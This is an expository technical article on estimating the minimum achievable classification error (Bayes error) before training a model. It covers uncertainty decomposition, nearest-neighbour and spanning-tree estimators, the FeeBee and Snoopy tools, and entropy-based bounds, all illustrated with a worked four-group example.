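# Detecting, before training, when the inputs do not determine the target

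## What it means for inputs not to determine the target

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples to predict a target, Y, from inputs, X. The inputs might be the pixels of a scan or a person's answers to a questionnaire, and the target might be a diagnosis or a school grade. Sometimes the inputs determine the target completely, as the digits of a whole number determine whether it is even. More often they determine it only partly. Two patients with identical scans can have different diseases, and a model that receives only the scan must give both the same answer, so it will be wrong about at least one of them no matter how well it is built.

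When the inputs do not determine the target, every model has a minimum error rate, and it is useful to know roughly what that minimum is before spending money on training. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) report in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* that the domain experts they worked with often expected an accuracy that no model could reach on their data. Defining the minimum error rate takes only basic probability, but estimating it from labelled examples is a separate problem.

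### The lowest achievable error

Take a target with two values, positive and negative. Among all the cases in the population that share the input x, some fraction are positive. That fraction is the class probability, η(x). The best single guess at x is the more probable label, and it fails with probability 1 minus the larger of η(x) and 1 − η(x). Averaging this over the inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any predictor can reach from those inputs. With any number of classes, and with p(y | x) for the probability of label y given input x, the formula is

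R* = E[ 1 − max_y p(y | X) ].

The Bayes classifier always picks the most probable label given the inputs. It serves mainly as a benchmark, because the true probabilities are rarely known.

Suppose a population consists of four equally sized groups, and the inputs identify only a person's group.

| Group | η | Best guess | Error of best guess | Entropy of label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | positive | 0.05 | 0.286 |
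| B | 0.80 | positive | 0.20 | 0.722 |
| C | 0.50 | either | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.05 | negative | 0.05 | 0.286 |
| Average | 0.575 | | **0.20** | 0.574 |

The Bayes error is 0.20, and group C accounts for 0.125 of it. Group D, where positives are rare, is as easy to predict as group A.

The last column uses a different measure, entropy. A label with probabilities p(y) has an entropy of −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Averaging this entropy over the inputs gives the conditional entropy, here 0.574 bits. Without any inputs, a label that is positive 57.5% of the time has an entropy of 0.984 bits, so knowing the group removes 0.410 bits on average. This reduction is the mutual information between the inputs and the target.

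A new question can lower the conditional entropy without lowering the Bayes error. Suppose it splits group B into equal halves with η = 0.6 and η = 1.0. "Positive" remains the best guess in both halves, so the Bayes error stays at 0.20, while the conditional entropy falls to 0.515 bits. People in the first half are now harder to predict than before (0.971 bits, up from 0.722), even though the average entropy has fallen.

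For a numerical target the usual measure is squared error, and the best prediction at x is the mean outcome among all cases with that input. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the expected squared error of any predictor into two parts that add up exactly. Irreducible error is the average variance of the outcome among people whose inputs are identical. Learning error is the average squared distance between the prediction and the true mean for such people. R-squared, the share of the target's variance that a predictor accounts for, is therefore highest when learning error is zero:

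highest R² = 1 − E[Var(Y | X)] / Var(Y).

If positive counts as 1 and negative as 0, the variance within a group is η(1 − η). This averages 0.126 over the four groups, and the total variance is 0.244. Even the best possible predictor from these inputs therefore has an R-squared of about 0.48, which many people would take as a sign of a mediocre model.

### New inputs can lower the limit, processing cannot

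Suppose an added input fully resolves group C, dividing its members into certain positives and certain negatives. The four groups' errors become 0.05, 0.20, 0 and 0.05, so the Bayes error drops from 0.20 to 0.075, and the highest R-squared rises to about 0.74. The people and their labels are the same as before, so the limit on prediction depends on the inputs as well as the target. Calling a target unpredictable is therefore incomplete without specifying the inputs.

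Transforming the existing inputs cannot make the best possible predictor more accurate. Any predictor that uses a processed version f(x) can also be built from x by computing f first, so the best predictor from x is at least as good as the best predictor from f(x). Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, derive this result from the convexity of the maximum. When processing merges several inputs into one, the largest class probability of the merged group cannot exceed the average of the original inputs' largest class probabilities.

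In the example, a transformation that merges groups A and D produces a single group with η = 0.50 and raises the Bayes error to 0.425. Merging A and B leaves the Bayes error unchanged, because the combined group has η = 0.875 and an error of 0.125, the average of 0.05 and 0.20. The conditional entropy still rises, to 0.593 bits. A one-to-one transformation loses no information, because x can be recovered from it. In Rimanic and colleagues' illustration, the absolute value |x| does lose information, because it maps one class onto the other.

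Information theory generalises this in the data processing inequality, which states that no processing of X can increase its mutual information with Y. Yet engineers routinely denoise images or convert text into embeddings (lists of numbers that a pretrained model computes) before classifying them, and accuracy often improves. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) explain why both are true in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* They first prove, for two classes, that processing never helps the Bayes classifier. They then study a classifier that has to learn from data in which each class is a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. It estimates each class's centre from N examples and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer estimated centre. If the classes are equally large, then for any finite N, reducing the number of dimensions in a suitable way lowers their approximation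 to this classifier's error rate.

The gain can be large. If the two class centres are each two standard deviations from their midpoint, with 1,000 dimensions and 100 examples per class, the Bayes error is 2.3%, and Turgeman and Tirer's formula gives the learned classifier an error of about 9.2%. Projecting the data onto 100 dimensions that preserve the separation between the centres reduces the classifier's error to about 3.0%. The Bayes error stays at 2.3% because the projection discards only noise, but the classifier learns more accurately from the same examples with fewer dimensions. An embedding that improves accuracy similarly makes the information in the input easier to learn from, without adding any about the case at hand.

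### Four causes of failure

A model may perform poorly because of missing inputs, noisy or ambiguous labels, too few examples or too little computation. Only missing inputs and bad labels can raise the Bayes error.

Interviews by Lundberg and colleagues show that an input may be missing because it lies in the future, because nobody asked about it, or because the question was too coarse. They interviewed 40 families from a long-running American survey. Hundreds of researchers had used the survey's data to predict children's grades at 15 from information gathered up to age 9. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. In the term that counted, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. No survey at age 9 could have recorded that. Another child, Hennessey, had been asked how close she felt to her mother and chose the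 lowest of four options, "not very close". The interviewers heard about physical fights and calls to the police, but in the data she looked the same as any child with a merely cool relationship. A single life story cannot prove that these circumstances caused the grades.

Label noise raises the Bayes error. In the simplest case, a fraction ρ of the labels are each replaced by one drawn uniformly from C classes, and a lemma from Renggli and colleagues gives the new Bayes error as R* + ρ(1 − 1/C − R*), where R* is the original Bayes error. Replacing 10% of the labels in the four-group example this way raises it from 0.20 to 0.23, which is the lowest error possible when predicting the recorded labels. A model trained on the noisy labels could still reach 0.20 against clean ones, because any group that had a more probable label keeps the same one.

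Biased labelling is more misleading because it can produce worthless labels with a Bayes error of zero, as it would if annotators marked every case positive. When competent annotators read the same item differently, the ambiguity affects the recorded labels much as noise does, though their disagreement may be informative.

Having too few training cases increases learning error but does not change irreducible (Bayes) error, so adding cases reduces only learning error. Adding inputs reduces irreducible error but may increase learning error, because there is more to learn. The grade-prediction task had 12,942 inputs and 2,121 training cases. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if an expert could cut the inputs to 1,000, a linear model with all pairwise interactions would have 500,500 parameters to estimate.

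The Bayes error also does not depend on how much computation is available, because it is defined over all predictors, including ones that no feasible model could match.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often divide these causes into aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when a predictor has the true class probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not having them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put both at fifty-fifty. A dictionary would settle the word's meaning but wouldn't help predict the toss. Similarly, a predictor that has learned that η = 0.50 in group C has no epistemic uncertainty there but has one bit of aleatoric uncertainty.

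Many papers instead define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part. This definition is incomplete unless it specifies what can reduce the uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as happened when a new input resolved group C. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that adding inputs also tends to increase epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. They conclude that both notions depend on the setting. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible only within a chosen modelling framework.

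Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) go further in their criticism. In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts), they imagine a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two, η = 0 or η = 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if that term means disagreement among the remaining models, but near its minimum if it means the number of models remaining. They also ask how to classify a chatbot's uncertainty when it could ask the user a follow-up question, since that uncertainty is irreducible given the conversation so far but reducible given one more turn.

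Researchers also disagree about how to classify model bias, the error that arises when a model's form cannot match the true η. Some count it as aleatoric because unlimited data would not remove it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, count it as epistemic and argue that current methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty miss it.

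Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that such confusion arises because two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers have in mind. Sale and colleagues replied in 2026 that the distinction is sound and that the alleged failures are flaws in particular mathematical frameworks. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) recount this exchange in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* and derive many of the competing measures from one formula by varying the model and the loss function. In their account, uncertainty can change with the data, the model capacity and the computation available to the learner, so anyone who calls uncertainty reducible or irreducible has to specify which of these may vary.

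Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that "epistemic" cannot mean "removable by more of the same data". The proof uses a task with two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair bit J. At input 0 every label is a fresh coin flip, and at input 1 the label always equals J. All the training data come from input 0, but the model must predict the label at input 1. A predictor with access to J would be certain of that label, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the standard measure (the mutual information between J and the label) classifies the whole bit as epistemic. More training examples from input 0 would provide no information about J, however many were added, whereas a single label from input 1 would reveal it.

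Young accordingly divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove. In the four-group example, if the training set contained nobody from group D, more examples from A, B and C would improve the estimates for those groups but, without some assumption linking the groups, would leave η in D unknown. A few dozen labelled cases from D would nearly settle it. In a noisy variant of Young's task where a small share of the training data does come from input 1, the number of examples required is inversely proportional to that share, so partial coverage can still require a lot of data.

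In practice, people apply the definition of epistemic uncertainty as "reducible" literally. Some active-learning systems, which choose what to label next, respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same distribution, and researchers validate uncertainty estimates by checking that they shrink as the dataset grows. Young raises the objection that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. That seems right about the word's meaning, and Young grants that earlier authors had already separated the source of an uncertainty from its reducibility.

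Young also tested the usual practical estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement among separately trained networks. In a version of the task where labels at input 1 contradict J 10% of the time, the true epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats (about 0.53 bits). Disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end, as all eight converged on the same hedged prediction.

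## Estimating the lowest achievable error from labelled examples

In the four-group example, anyone with enough labelled people from each group could estimate the Bayes error by counting. The share of the less common label in each group, averaged over the groups, approaches 0.20 as the sample grows. With few people per group, this estimate tends to be too low. In samples of ten people from group C, the less common label makes up 37.7% of the sample on average, although its true share is 50%.

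In most real datasets, no two inputs, such as photographs or patient records, are identical. Each input occurs once, with one label, so counting the labels for each input would make the target look perfectly predictable. An estimator therefore has to pool the labels of similar inputs, and the main methods differ in how they do this.

### The nearest-neighbour bounds

The nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the label of the most similar training example. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967, in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, that with unlimited data its error rate lies between the Bayes error and about twice the Bayes error. Measuring the classifier's error rate therefore gives a range for the Bayes error, from about half the measured rate up to the measured rate itself.

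The argument for two classes is short. As the training set grows, the nearest example to x gets arbitrarily close to it, and under mild assumptions that example is positive with a probability close to η(x). Its label and the new case's label then behave like two independent tosses of the same coin. The classifier errs when the tosses differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). Write r(x) for the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), which is the Bayes classifier's error at x. The limiting error of the nearest-neighbour classifier is

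R_NN = E[ 2 r(X) (1 − r(X)) ].

Since r is never above one half, the factor 2(1 − r) is at least 1, and so R_NN is at least R*. In the other direction, the average of r² is at least the square of the average of r, so R_NN is at most 2R*(1 − R*). Solving for R* gives

(1 − √(1 − 2R_NN)) / 2 ≤ R* ≤ R_NN.

Suppose each of the four groups occupies its own region of the input space, so that a person's nearest neighbour comes from the same group. The classifier's error is 0.095 in groups A and D, 0.32 in B and 0.50 in C, an average of 0.2525. The resulting interval for the lowest achievable error runs from 0.148 to 0.2525 and contains the true value of 0.20.

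More data would not narrow this interval, because populations with different Bayes errors can have the same R_NN. If everyone had an r of 0.148, the Bayes error would be 0.148 and R_NN would be 0.2525. If the target were a coin flip for 50.5% of people and certain for the rest, both would be 0.2525. The interval can still show that a new input helps. When an added input resolves group C, R_NN falls to 0.1275 and the interval becomes 0.068 to 0.1275, entirely below the old one.

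For C classes, Renggli and colleagues give Cover and Hart's lower bound as

R* ≥ R_NN / (1 + √(1 − C·R_NN / (C − 1))).

Letting several neighbours vote brings the classifier closer to the Bayes error. With five neighbours, its limiting error in the four-group example is 0.209. Dividing this error by 1 + √(1/5) gives Luc Devroye's lower bound on the Bayes error for two classes, 0.145, which is slightly weaker than the 0.148 from a single neighbour. With more than two classes, no known bound for several neighbours is as strong as Cover and Hart's for one.

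### Measuring how far the classes overlap

Another approach compares the distribution of inputs among positives with that among negatives. The more the two overlap, the harder the target is to predict. A divergence is a number that expresses how different two distributions are, and Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, base their bounds on one named after Norbert Henze and Mathew Penrose. If the classes have shares p and q and densities f₀ and f₁, their slightly modified version is

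D = ∫ (p f₀(x) − q f₁(x))² / (p f₀(x) + q f₁(x)) dx,

which equals the average of (2η − 1)². It is 0 if every case is a coin flip and 1 if the inputs determine every label. Berisha and colleagues prove that

½ − ½√D ≤ R* ≤ ½ − ½D.

In the four-group example, D is the average of 0.81, 0.36, 0 and 0.81, which is 0.495. The interval is again exactly 0.148 to 0.2525, because ½ − ½D equals R_NN. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, an older and widely used measure of overlap, gives a wider interval of 0.128 to 0.334. Berisha and colleagues prove that the interval from D is at least as tight as the Bhattacharyya interval whenever the two classes are equally common.

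This divergence is practical because it can be estimated without estimating the densities. The procedure joins all the data points, positive and negative, into a minimal spanning tree, which is the connected network of straight lines with the smallest total length. It then counts the lines that connect a positive to a negative. As the sample grows, the share of such lines approaches R_NN, because the tree mostly links close neighbours. A tree on 1,000 people from the four groups has 999 lines, and about 252 of them would connect opposite labels.

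The original method needs a separate tree for every pair of classes, or 4,950 trees for 100 classes. Yasaei Sekeh, Oselio and Hero (2018), in *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error*, replace these with one tree over the whole dataset and prove that the new bounds are tighter than the pairwise ones. Their lower bound is algebraically the same as Cover and Hart's, so with unlimited data the tree and nearest-neighbour methods give the same interval.

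*Learning to Benchmark* (Noshad, Xu and Hero, 2019) estimates the Bayes error itself. It starts with the error from always guessing the more common class, then subtracts the amount by which knowing the inputs can reduce that error. In the four-group example, always guessing "positive" gives an error of 0.425. "Negative" is the better guess only in group D, where it lowers the error from 0.95 to 0.05. This reduces the error over the whole population by 0.225, to 0.20.

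Noshad and colleagues' method finds where the guess should change by drawing a ball around each data point and counting the examples of each class inside it. A large ball mixes regions with different class probabilities, while a small one contains too few examples. The method therefore takes a weighted average of the estimates from several radii, with some negative weights, so that the leading errors caused by the size of the balls cancel out. The mean squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N examples, however many dimensions the input has.

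That guarantee depends on strong assumptions. In d dimensions, the densities must have at least d derivatives. Images in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so their densities must have at least 784 derivatives, and no dataset could confirm that these exist. The method estimated a Bayes error of 0.14% for MNIST, when the best network on the authors' list had an error of 0.21%.

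*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) describes a 2021 method that uses the fact that one-to-one transformations leave the Bayes error unchanged. The method trains a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps the data to Gaussian distributions, and computes the Bayes error of those Gaussians. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the flow fits the data, and the method needs too much memory to be practical when the inputs have many dimensions. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) deals partly with a different quantity, the best achievable AUC, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

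### What a finite sample does to the estimates

The nearest-neighbour and spanning-tree bounds assume unlimited data. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), which tests nearest-neighbour estimators on tasks with exactly known class probabilities, notes that the estimators' bounds describe the limiting error and are not confidence intervals for a finite sample.

In a finite sample, the nearest neighbour is some distance away and may have a different class probability. Suppose that in the four-group example 40% of people have a nearest neighbour drawn at random from the whole population, and the rest have one from their own group. The measured nearest-neighbour error then rises from 0.2525 to 0.347. Putting 0.347 into Cover and Hart's formula gives a "lower bound" of 0.223, which is above the true Bayes error of 0.20.

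Estimating the lowest achievable error takes more examples in higher dimensions, because neighbours are farther apart. Under mild assumptions, the excess error of the nearest-neighbour classifier shrinks like n^(−2/d), where n is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. Halving the excess takes twice as many examples in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in 20. Yasaei Sekeh, Noshad and colleagues (2018) derive an upper limit on the bias of the spanning-tree estimate in *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds*. Even for the smoothest densities they consider, halving that limit takes 16 times as many examples in two dimensions and 65,536 times as many in eight, though the actual bias may shrink faster.

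In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025), Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi measured how many examples the estimators need. They simulated two-class problems with known Bayes errors between 1% and 49%, with over 2,500 simulations for each combination of design, sample size and number of features. An estimator passed if the middle 95% of its errors spanned less than five percentage points. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall. Across all four designs, they recommend at least 1,000 examples per class with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four. In the hardest design, where the classes formed alternating rings of a bull's-eye, no method passed with six or more features, even with 2,500 examples per class.

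It also matters whether an estimate is too high or too low. In a design with clusters of points, 20 features and 1,000 examples per class, 95% of the raw nearest-neighbour errors fell between 0.3 points below the true Bayes error and 10.4 points above it, using the number of neighbours that gave the lowest error. After these errors were converted to lower bounds, the range was from 9.6 points below to 5.0 points above. Kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every example and adds the bumps up to estimate each class's density, gave estimates that were too low. With ten features and 2,500 examples per class, its typical error was about 29 points, mostly because it made the classes look too separate.

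Some of the scatter is unavoidable. When Wheat and colleagues ran the Bayes classifier itself on the samples in the same 20-feature design, its error still ranged from 1.7 points above the true value to 1.9 points below. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) does not assume random sampling, and its bounds hold exactly for a finite dataset. But they apply to the best achievable error on that dataset, so they do not directly show how well a model could do on new cases.

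### Testing estimators by adding label noise

Simulated problems have a known Bayes error but are much simpler than photographs or text, and nobody knows the true Bayes error for real data. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, therefore add a known amount of label noise to real datasets. They replace a fraction ρ of the labels with random ones, which changes each class probability from p(y | x) to (1 − ρ)p(y | x) + ρ/C. By the label-noise formula given earlier, this raises the Bayes error from R to R + ρ(1 − 1/C − R). In the four-group example, replacing 40% of the labels raises it from 0.20 to 0.32.

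On real data R is unknown, but it must lie between zero and the error of the best published model. For CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the best model's error was 0.5%. If 40% of the labels are replaced, the formula gives a new Bayes error between 36.0% and 36.3%, so any estimate well outside this range is wrong. The test is much weaker when the best model has a high error. For Yelp reviews with five possible star ratings, the best model's error was 27.8%, and the same amount of noise gives a range of 32.0% to 48.7%.

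FeeBee, the paper's testing framework, repeats this at 11 noise levels from 0 to 100% and measures how far an estimator's curve falls outside the permitted range. The score is 0 if the curve never leaves the range, and random guessing scores 1. The paper compares seven estimators on six datasets, running each on a collection of embeddings. The table gives the scores of five methods as estimators of a lower bound.

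| Dataset | One neighbour | Several neighbours | Spanning tree | Kernel density | Extrapolated neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| SST2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
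| Yelp (reviews) | 0.03 | 0.00 | no result | 0.20 | no result |

The neighbour and spanning-tree methods did best. Their errors were mostly overestimates, which better embeddings would reduce. Kernel density estimation and extrapolation, which projects the error to an infinite sample, also produced substantial underestimates. No method was consistently best at estimating an upper bound. The perfect score on Yelp reflects a weak test, since the estimates there visibly tracked the noise poorly.

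These scores are also best cases, because each uses the embedding and settings that gave the method its lowest score. Someone with a new dataset could not identify that embedding and those settings without running the same experiment. For the single-neighbour and spanning-tree methods, choosing the embedding with the lowest estimate on the original labels gave nearly their best score on every dataset with a result, whereas every other method did much worse on at least some datasets.

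FeeBee also tests only one source of error. Uniform noise affects every input equally, while in many real tasks the uncertain cases lie where two classes meet. Wheat and colleagues preferred to simulate such blurred borders because the structure of the data can affect an estimator even when the Bayes error is the same. Where the original error is tiny, the range gives little information about R itself. The best MNIST result listed in the FeeBee paper is an error of 0.13%, which is lower than Noshad and colleagues' estimate of the minimum by one image in the 10,000-image test set, too little to count against the estimate.

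### Snoopy

Snoopy, the system that Renggli and colleagues built for feasibility studies, takes a labelled dataset and a target accuracy from the user. It then uses the single-neighbour estimator to give a yes-or-no answer on whether the target is achievable.

1. It converts the inputs into many different embeddings. The authors collected more than 15 transformations each for images and text, most of them from publicly available pretrained models.
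2. For each embedding, it finds every test case's nearest neighbour in the training set and records how often the two labels differ.
3. It converts each of these error rates into an estimate of the Bayes error with Cover and Hart's lower-bound formula.
4. It takes the lowest estimate.
5. It reports "realistic" if that estimate is no higher than the error the target allows, and "unrealistic" otherwise.

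Taking the minimum protects against embeddings that discard useful information. An embedding that merges groups A and D has a nearest-neighbour error of 0.455 even with unlimited data, and the formula converts this to 0.35. If another embedding keeps all four groups apart, its estimate is 0.148, and Snoopy uses that lower estimate. No single embedding was best in every Snoopy experiment. On IMDB, using a sentence encoder instead of the language model XLNet doubled the gap between the estimate and the best published error, but on SST2 XLNet was the worse choice.

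Computing the embeddings takes most of Snoopy's running time. Snoopy processes the data in batches and drops the less promising embeddings along the way. On one graphics processor, it took about 16 minutes for CIFAR-100 and almost 8.5 hours for Yelp, which has 500,000 training examples. Fine-tuning an image model on CIFAR-100 took almost 10 hours for one of the 56 recommended settings.

Renggli and colleagues tested Snoopy on the same six datasets, with no added noise and with 20% and 40% of the labels randomised. They compared it with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained on the same embeddings, and with two approaches that need more computation, automated model searches and the fine-tuning of large pretrained models. Snoopy's estimates were generally as good as or better than the alternatives', and usually took far less time. Logistic regression was slightly more accurate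 on IMDB and SST2. On versions of the CIFAR datasets with real annotators' mistakes, Snoopy was faster and more accurate than all the alternatives, although the researchers could only place the true Bayes error within a wide range.

A proxy model's accuracy is hard to use in a feasibility study because a better model may do more. Scaling the proxy's error down by a constant does not solve this. In the FeeBee experiments on Yelp, logistic regression gave a better upper bound than a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, but no scaling constant tested made it a better lower bound.

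Snoopy was also tested with a simulated user who cleans labels until the target accuracy is within reach. Changing a label does not change which examples are neighbours, so Snoopy can update its estimate in 0.2 milliseconds with 50,000 training and 10,000 test examples. When labels were cheap to correct, checking with Snoopy cost much less than repeatedly training an expensive model. With logistic regression, the user usually cleaned more labels than necessary, because its lower accuracy made the target look out of reach for longer.

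### Why "unrealistic" deserves less trust than "realistic"

For any one embedding, Renggli and colleagues' analysis amounts to

estimate = R* + embedding loss + finite-sample excess − slack in the bound.

The embedding loss is how much the Bayes error increases because the embedding discards information. The finite-sample excess comes from neighbours that are too far away, and the slack is the gap between the Bayes error and Cover and Hart's lower bound on it.

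With unlimited data and an embedding that loses no information, the slack would be the only remaining source of error. Snoopy's "unrealistic" verdicts would then always be correct, but it could still call an unachievable target "realistic". In the four-group example, the estimate would be 0.148, so Snoopy would accept a target accuracy of 83% even though no predictor can exceed 80%.

In practice the other two terms usually outweigh the slack. With 40% of neighbours drawn at random, as calculated earlier, the estimate is 0.223, and Snoopy would reject a target of 79% accuracy that a good model could reach. If every embedding's estimate is too high, the minimum is also too high, and every "realistic" verdict is correct. "Unrealistic" may then only mean that the dataset is too small or that none of the embeddings suits the task. Renggli and colleagues therefore advise users to generally trust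 "realistic" and to be more cautious about "unrealistic". They designed the system to err towards "unrealistic" because a wrong "realistic" can lead a user to start an expensive training run that is bound to fail.

Their evidence that estimates are usually too high comes largely from datasets with little natural error and uniform label noise. This setting favours the method because, if the original labels are perfectly predictable, uniform noise gives every input the same minimum error, which is the case where Cover and Hart's lower bound equals the true minimum error. In a task that mixes clear cases with inputs whose labels are effectively random, the bound can be far below the true minimum, so with plenty of data and a good embedding a "realistic" verdict could be wrong.

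A small test set can also make the minimum too low. SST2 has only 872 test cases, so an error rate near 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the lowest of 15 such estimates is likely to be low partly by chance. Renggli and colleagues saw much more instability on SST2 than on the larger datasets.

Snoopy plots its estimates against the number of training examples to help users judge a verdict. If the curve is still falling at the full sample size, an "unrealistic" verdict may reflect a lack of data. A flat curve makes that less likely, but a better embedding could still lower the estimate.

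## Turning entropy and mutual information into limits on accuracy

Like the nearest-neighbour error, conditional entropy bounds the Bayes error from above and below. It is most useful when the target has many classes or is part of a sequence, or when a forecaster has to state probabilities instead of a single best guess.

### Fano's inequality

Robert Fano derived the lower end of the interval in the early 1950s. If a predictor has an error rate of R on a target with C classes, then

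H(Y | X) ≤ h(R) + R log₂(C − 1).

Here H(Y | X) is the conditional entropy in bits, and h(R) = −R log₂ R − (1 − R) log₂(1 − R) is the entropy of an event with probability R.

To see why, suppose someone who knows the input and the predictor's guess learns the true label in two steps. The first step reveals whether the guess was right, which supplies at most h(R) bits on average. The second step, needed only the fraction R of the time that the guess was wrong, reveals which of the other C − 1 labels is correct and supplies at most log₂(C − 1) bits each time. Together the steps reveal the label, so on average they must supply at least H(Y | X) bits, the uncertainty left after seeing the input.

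With two classes the second term is zero, because knowing that a guess is wrong determines the label. The four-group example has a conditional entropy of 0.574 bits, and h(R) reaches that value at R = 0.136, so no predictor that uses only the group can have an error below 0.136. A simpler version of the inequality replaces h(R) with its maximum of 1, giving R ≥ (H(Y | X) − 1) / log₂ C. This version is useless for two classes because the conditional entropy is then at most 1 bit.

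### The upper limit and the width of the interval

The Bayes error is also at most half the conditional entropy in bits:

R* ≤ H(Y | X) / 2.

This is usually called the Hellman-Raviv bound, though Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, also credit it to Baladová and to Chu and Chueh. For two classes, h(r) is at least 2r when r is between 0 and one half, so the error at each input is at most half the entropy there. Averaging over the inputs gives the bound. In the four-group example, the upper limit on the error is 0.287.

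Sason and Verdú also list the bound 1 − 2^(−H), where H is the conditional entropy in bits. This bound is tighter once H exceeds 1 bit. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) pairs Fano's limit with an upper limit from Kovalevskij that consists of straight-line segments. For two classes, this upper limit is the same as the Hellman-Raviv bound.

The resulting interval, 0.136 to 0.287, contains the true value of 0.20 but is wider than the interval from the nearest-neighbour error, 0.148 to 0.2525. For two classes and unlimited data, the nearest-neighbour interval always lies inside the entropy interval.

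The entropy interval is wide for the same reason as the nearest-neighbour one: very different populations can have the same conditional entropy. If the less likely label had a probability of 0.136 for everyone, the conditional entropy would be 0.574 bits and the Bayes error 0.136. If the label were a coin flip for 57.4% of people and certain for the rest, the conditional entropy would be the same but the Bayes error 0.287. Both ends of the interval are therefore possible, so no formula that uses only the entropy could narrow it.

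For two classes, the interval is widest at a conditional entropy of 0.722 bits, where it runs from 0.200 to 0.361. It shrinks to a point at 0 bits and at 1 bit. Near 0 bits the interval is narrow, but its ends still differ by a large factor. At 0.1 bits, for example, it runs from 0.013 to 0.050, so the upper end is about four times the lower.

This matters when comparing sets of inputs. Resolving group C lowers the conditional entropy to 0.324 bits and the interval for the Bayes error to 0.059–0.162, which overlaps the old interval. The Bayes error falls from 0.20 to 0.075, but the two entropies alone would not prove that it had fallen. The earlier split of group B, for example, lowered the entropy but left the Bayes error at 0.20.

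*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) gives a second proof of Fano's inequality that shows more clearly where the lower limit loses precision. The first step keeps the probability of the most likely label at each input and spreads the rest evenly over the other labels, which can only raise the entropy. The second step replaces the top probabilities with their average, which can only raise the entropy again because it is now a concave function of the top probability. The first step loses no precision if the other labels are already equally likely, and the second loses none if the top probability is the same at every input. With two classes, only the second step can lose precision.

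With many classes, Fano's inequality can greatly underestimate the minimum error. For 10 classes and a conditional entropy of 2 bits, it gives a lower bound of 0.34 on the error. Adding 90 labels that never occur reduces the bound to 0.19, because the formula now uses C = 100, although the task is no easier.

The best-known application is to human movement. According to Xu and colleagues, Song and colleagues treated each phone user's locations as a sequence of cell towers and estimated its entropy with a method from data compression. At each point in the sequence, the method measures the shortest stretch starting there that has not occurred earlier. Longer stretches indicate lower entropy. Applying Fano's inequality to this entropy gave an upper bound of 93% on the accuracy of predicting the next location, though even the best possible predictor could fall well short of it. Researchers have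 made similar calculations for emotion labels, estimating the entropy from several annotators' answers.

### The exact limit for probability forecasts

For forecasts in the form of probabilities, information theory gives an exact limit instead of an interval. The log loss of a forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the label that occurred, so a confident mistake is expensive. If p is the true distribution of the label at an input and q the forecast, then

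expected log loss = H(Y | X) + E[D(p ‖ q)],

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The lowest possible loss is therefore the conditional entropy. A forecaster who ignores the inputs and always states the base rates has an expected loss equal to the label's entropy, H(Y). The largest possible gain over the base rate is the difference between the two, which is the mutual information.

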